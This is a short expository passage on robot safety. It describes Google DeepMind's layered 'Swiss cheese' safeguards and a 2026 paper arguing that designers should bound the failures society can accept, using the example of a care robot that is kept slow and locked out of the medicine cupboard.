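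Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards for robots, so that safety does not depend on the model's values alone. It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) go further in *Acceptable Misalignment*. They argue that full alignment is impossible for robots that keep learning new skills, because values change, people disagree about who should choose them, and designers may be unable to teach them in all their complexity. They conclude that designers should ask which failures society could accept. In their view, the remaining risk must be limited and justified, and people must be able to revise their assessment of it.

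They compare this to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the builder does, but the builder can keep them from falling from a great height or onto concrete. "Impossible" seems too strong for a narrow value like leaving vases alone, which a robot might learn well enough for any practical purpose, but it is a sensible starting assumption for the care of old people. A care robot that moves slowly and cannot open the medicine cupboard can do only limited harm, whatever it has learned from its rewards.
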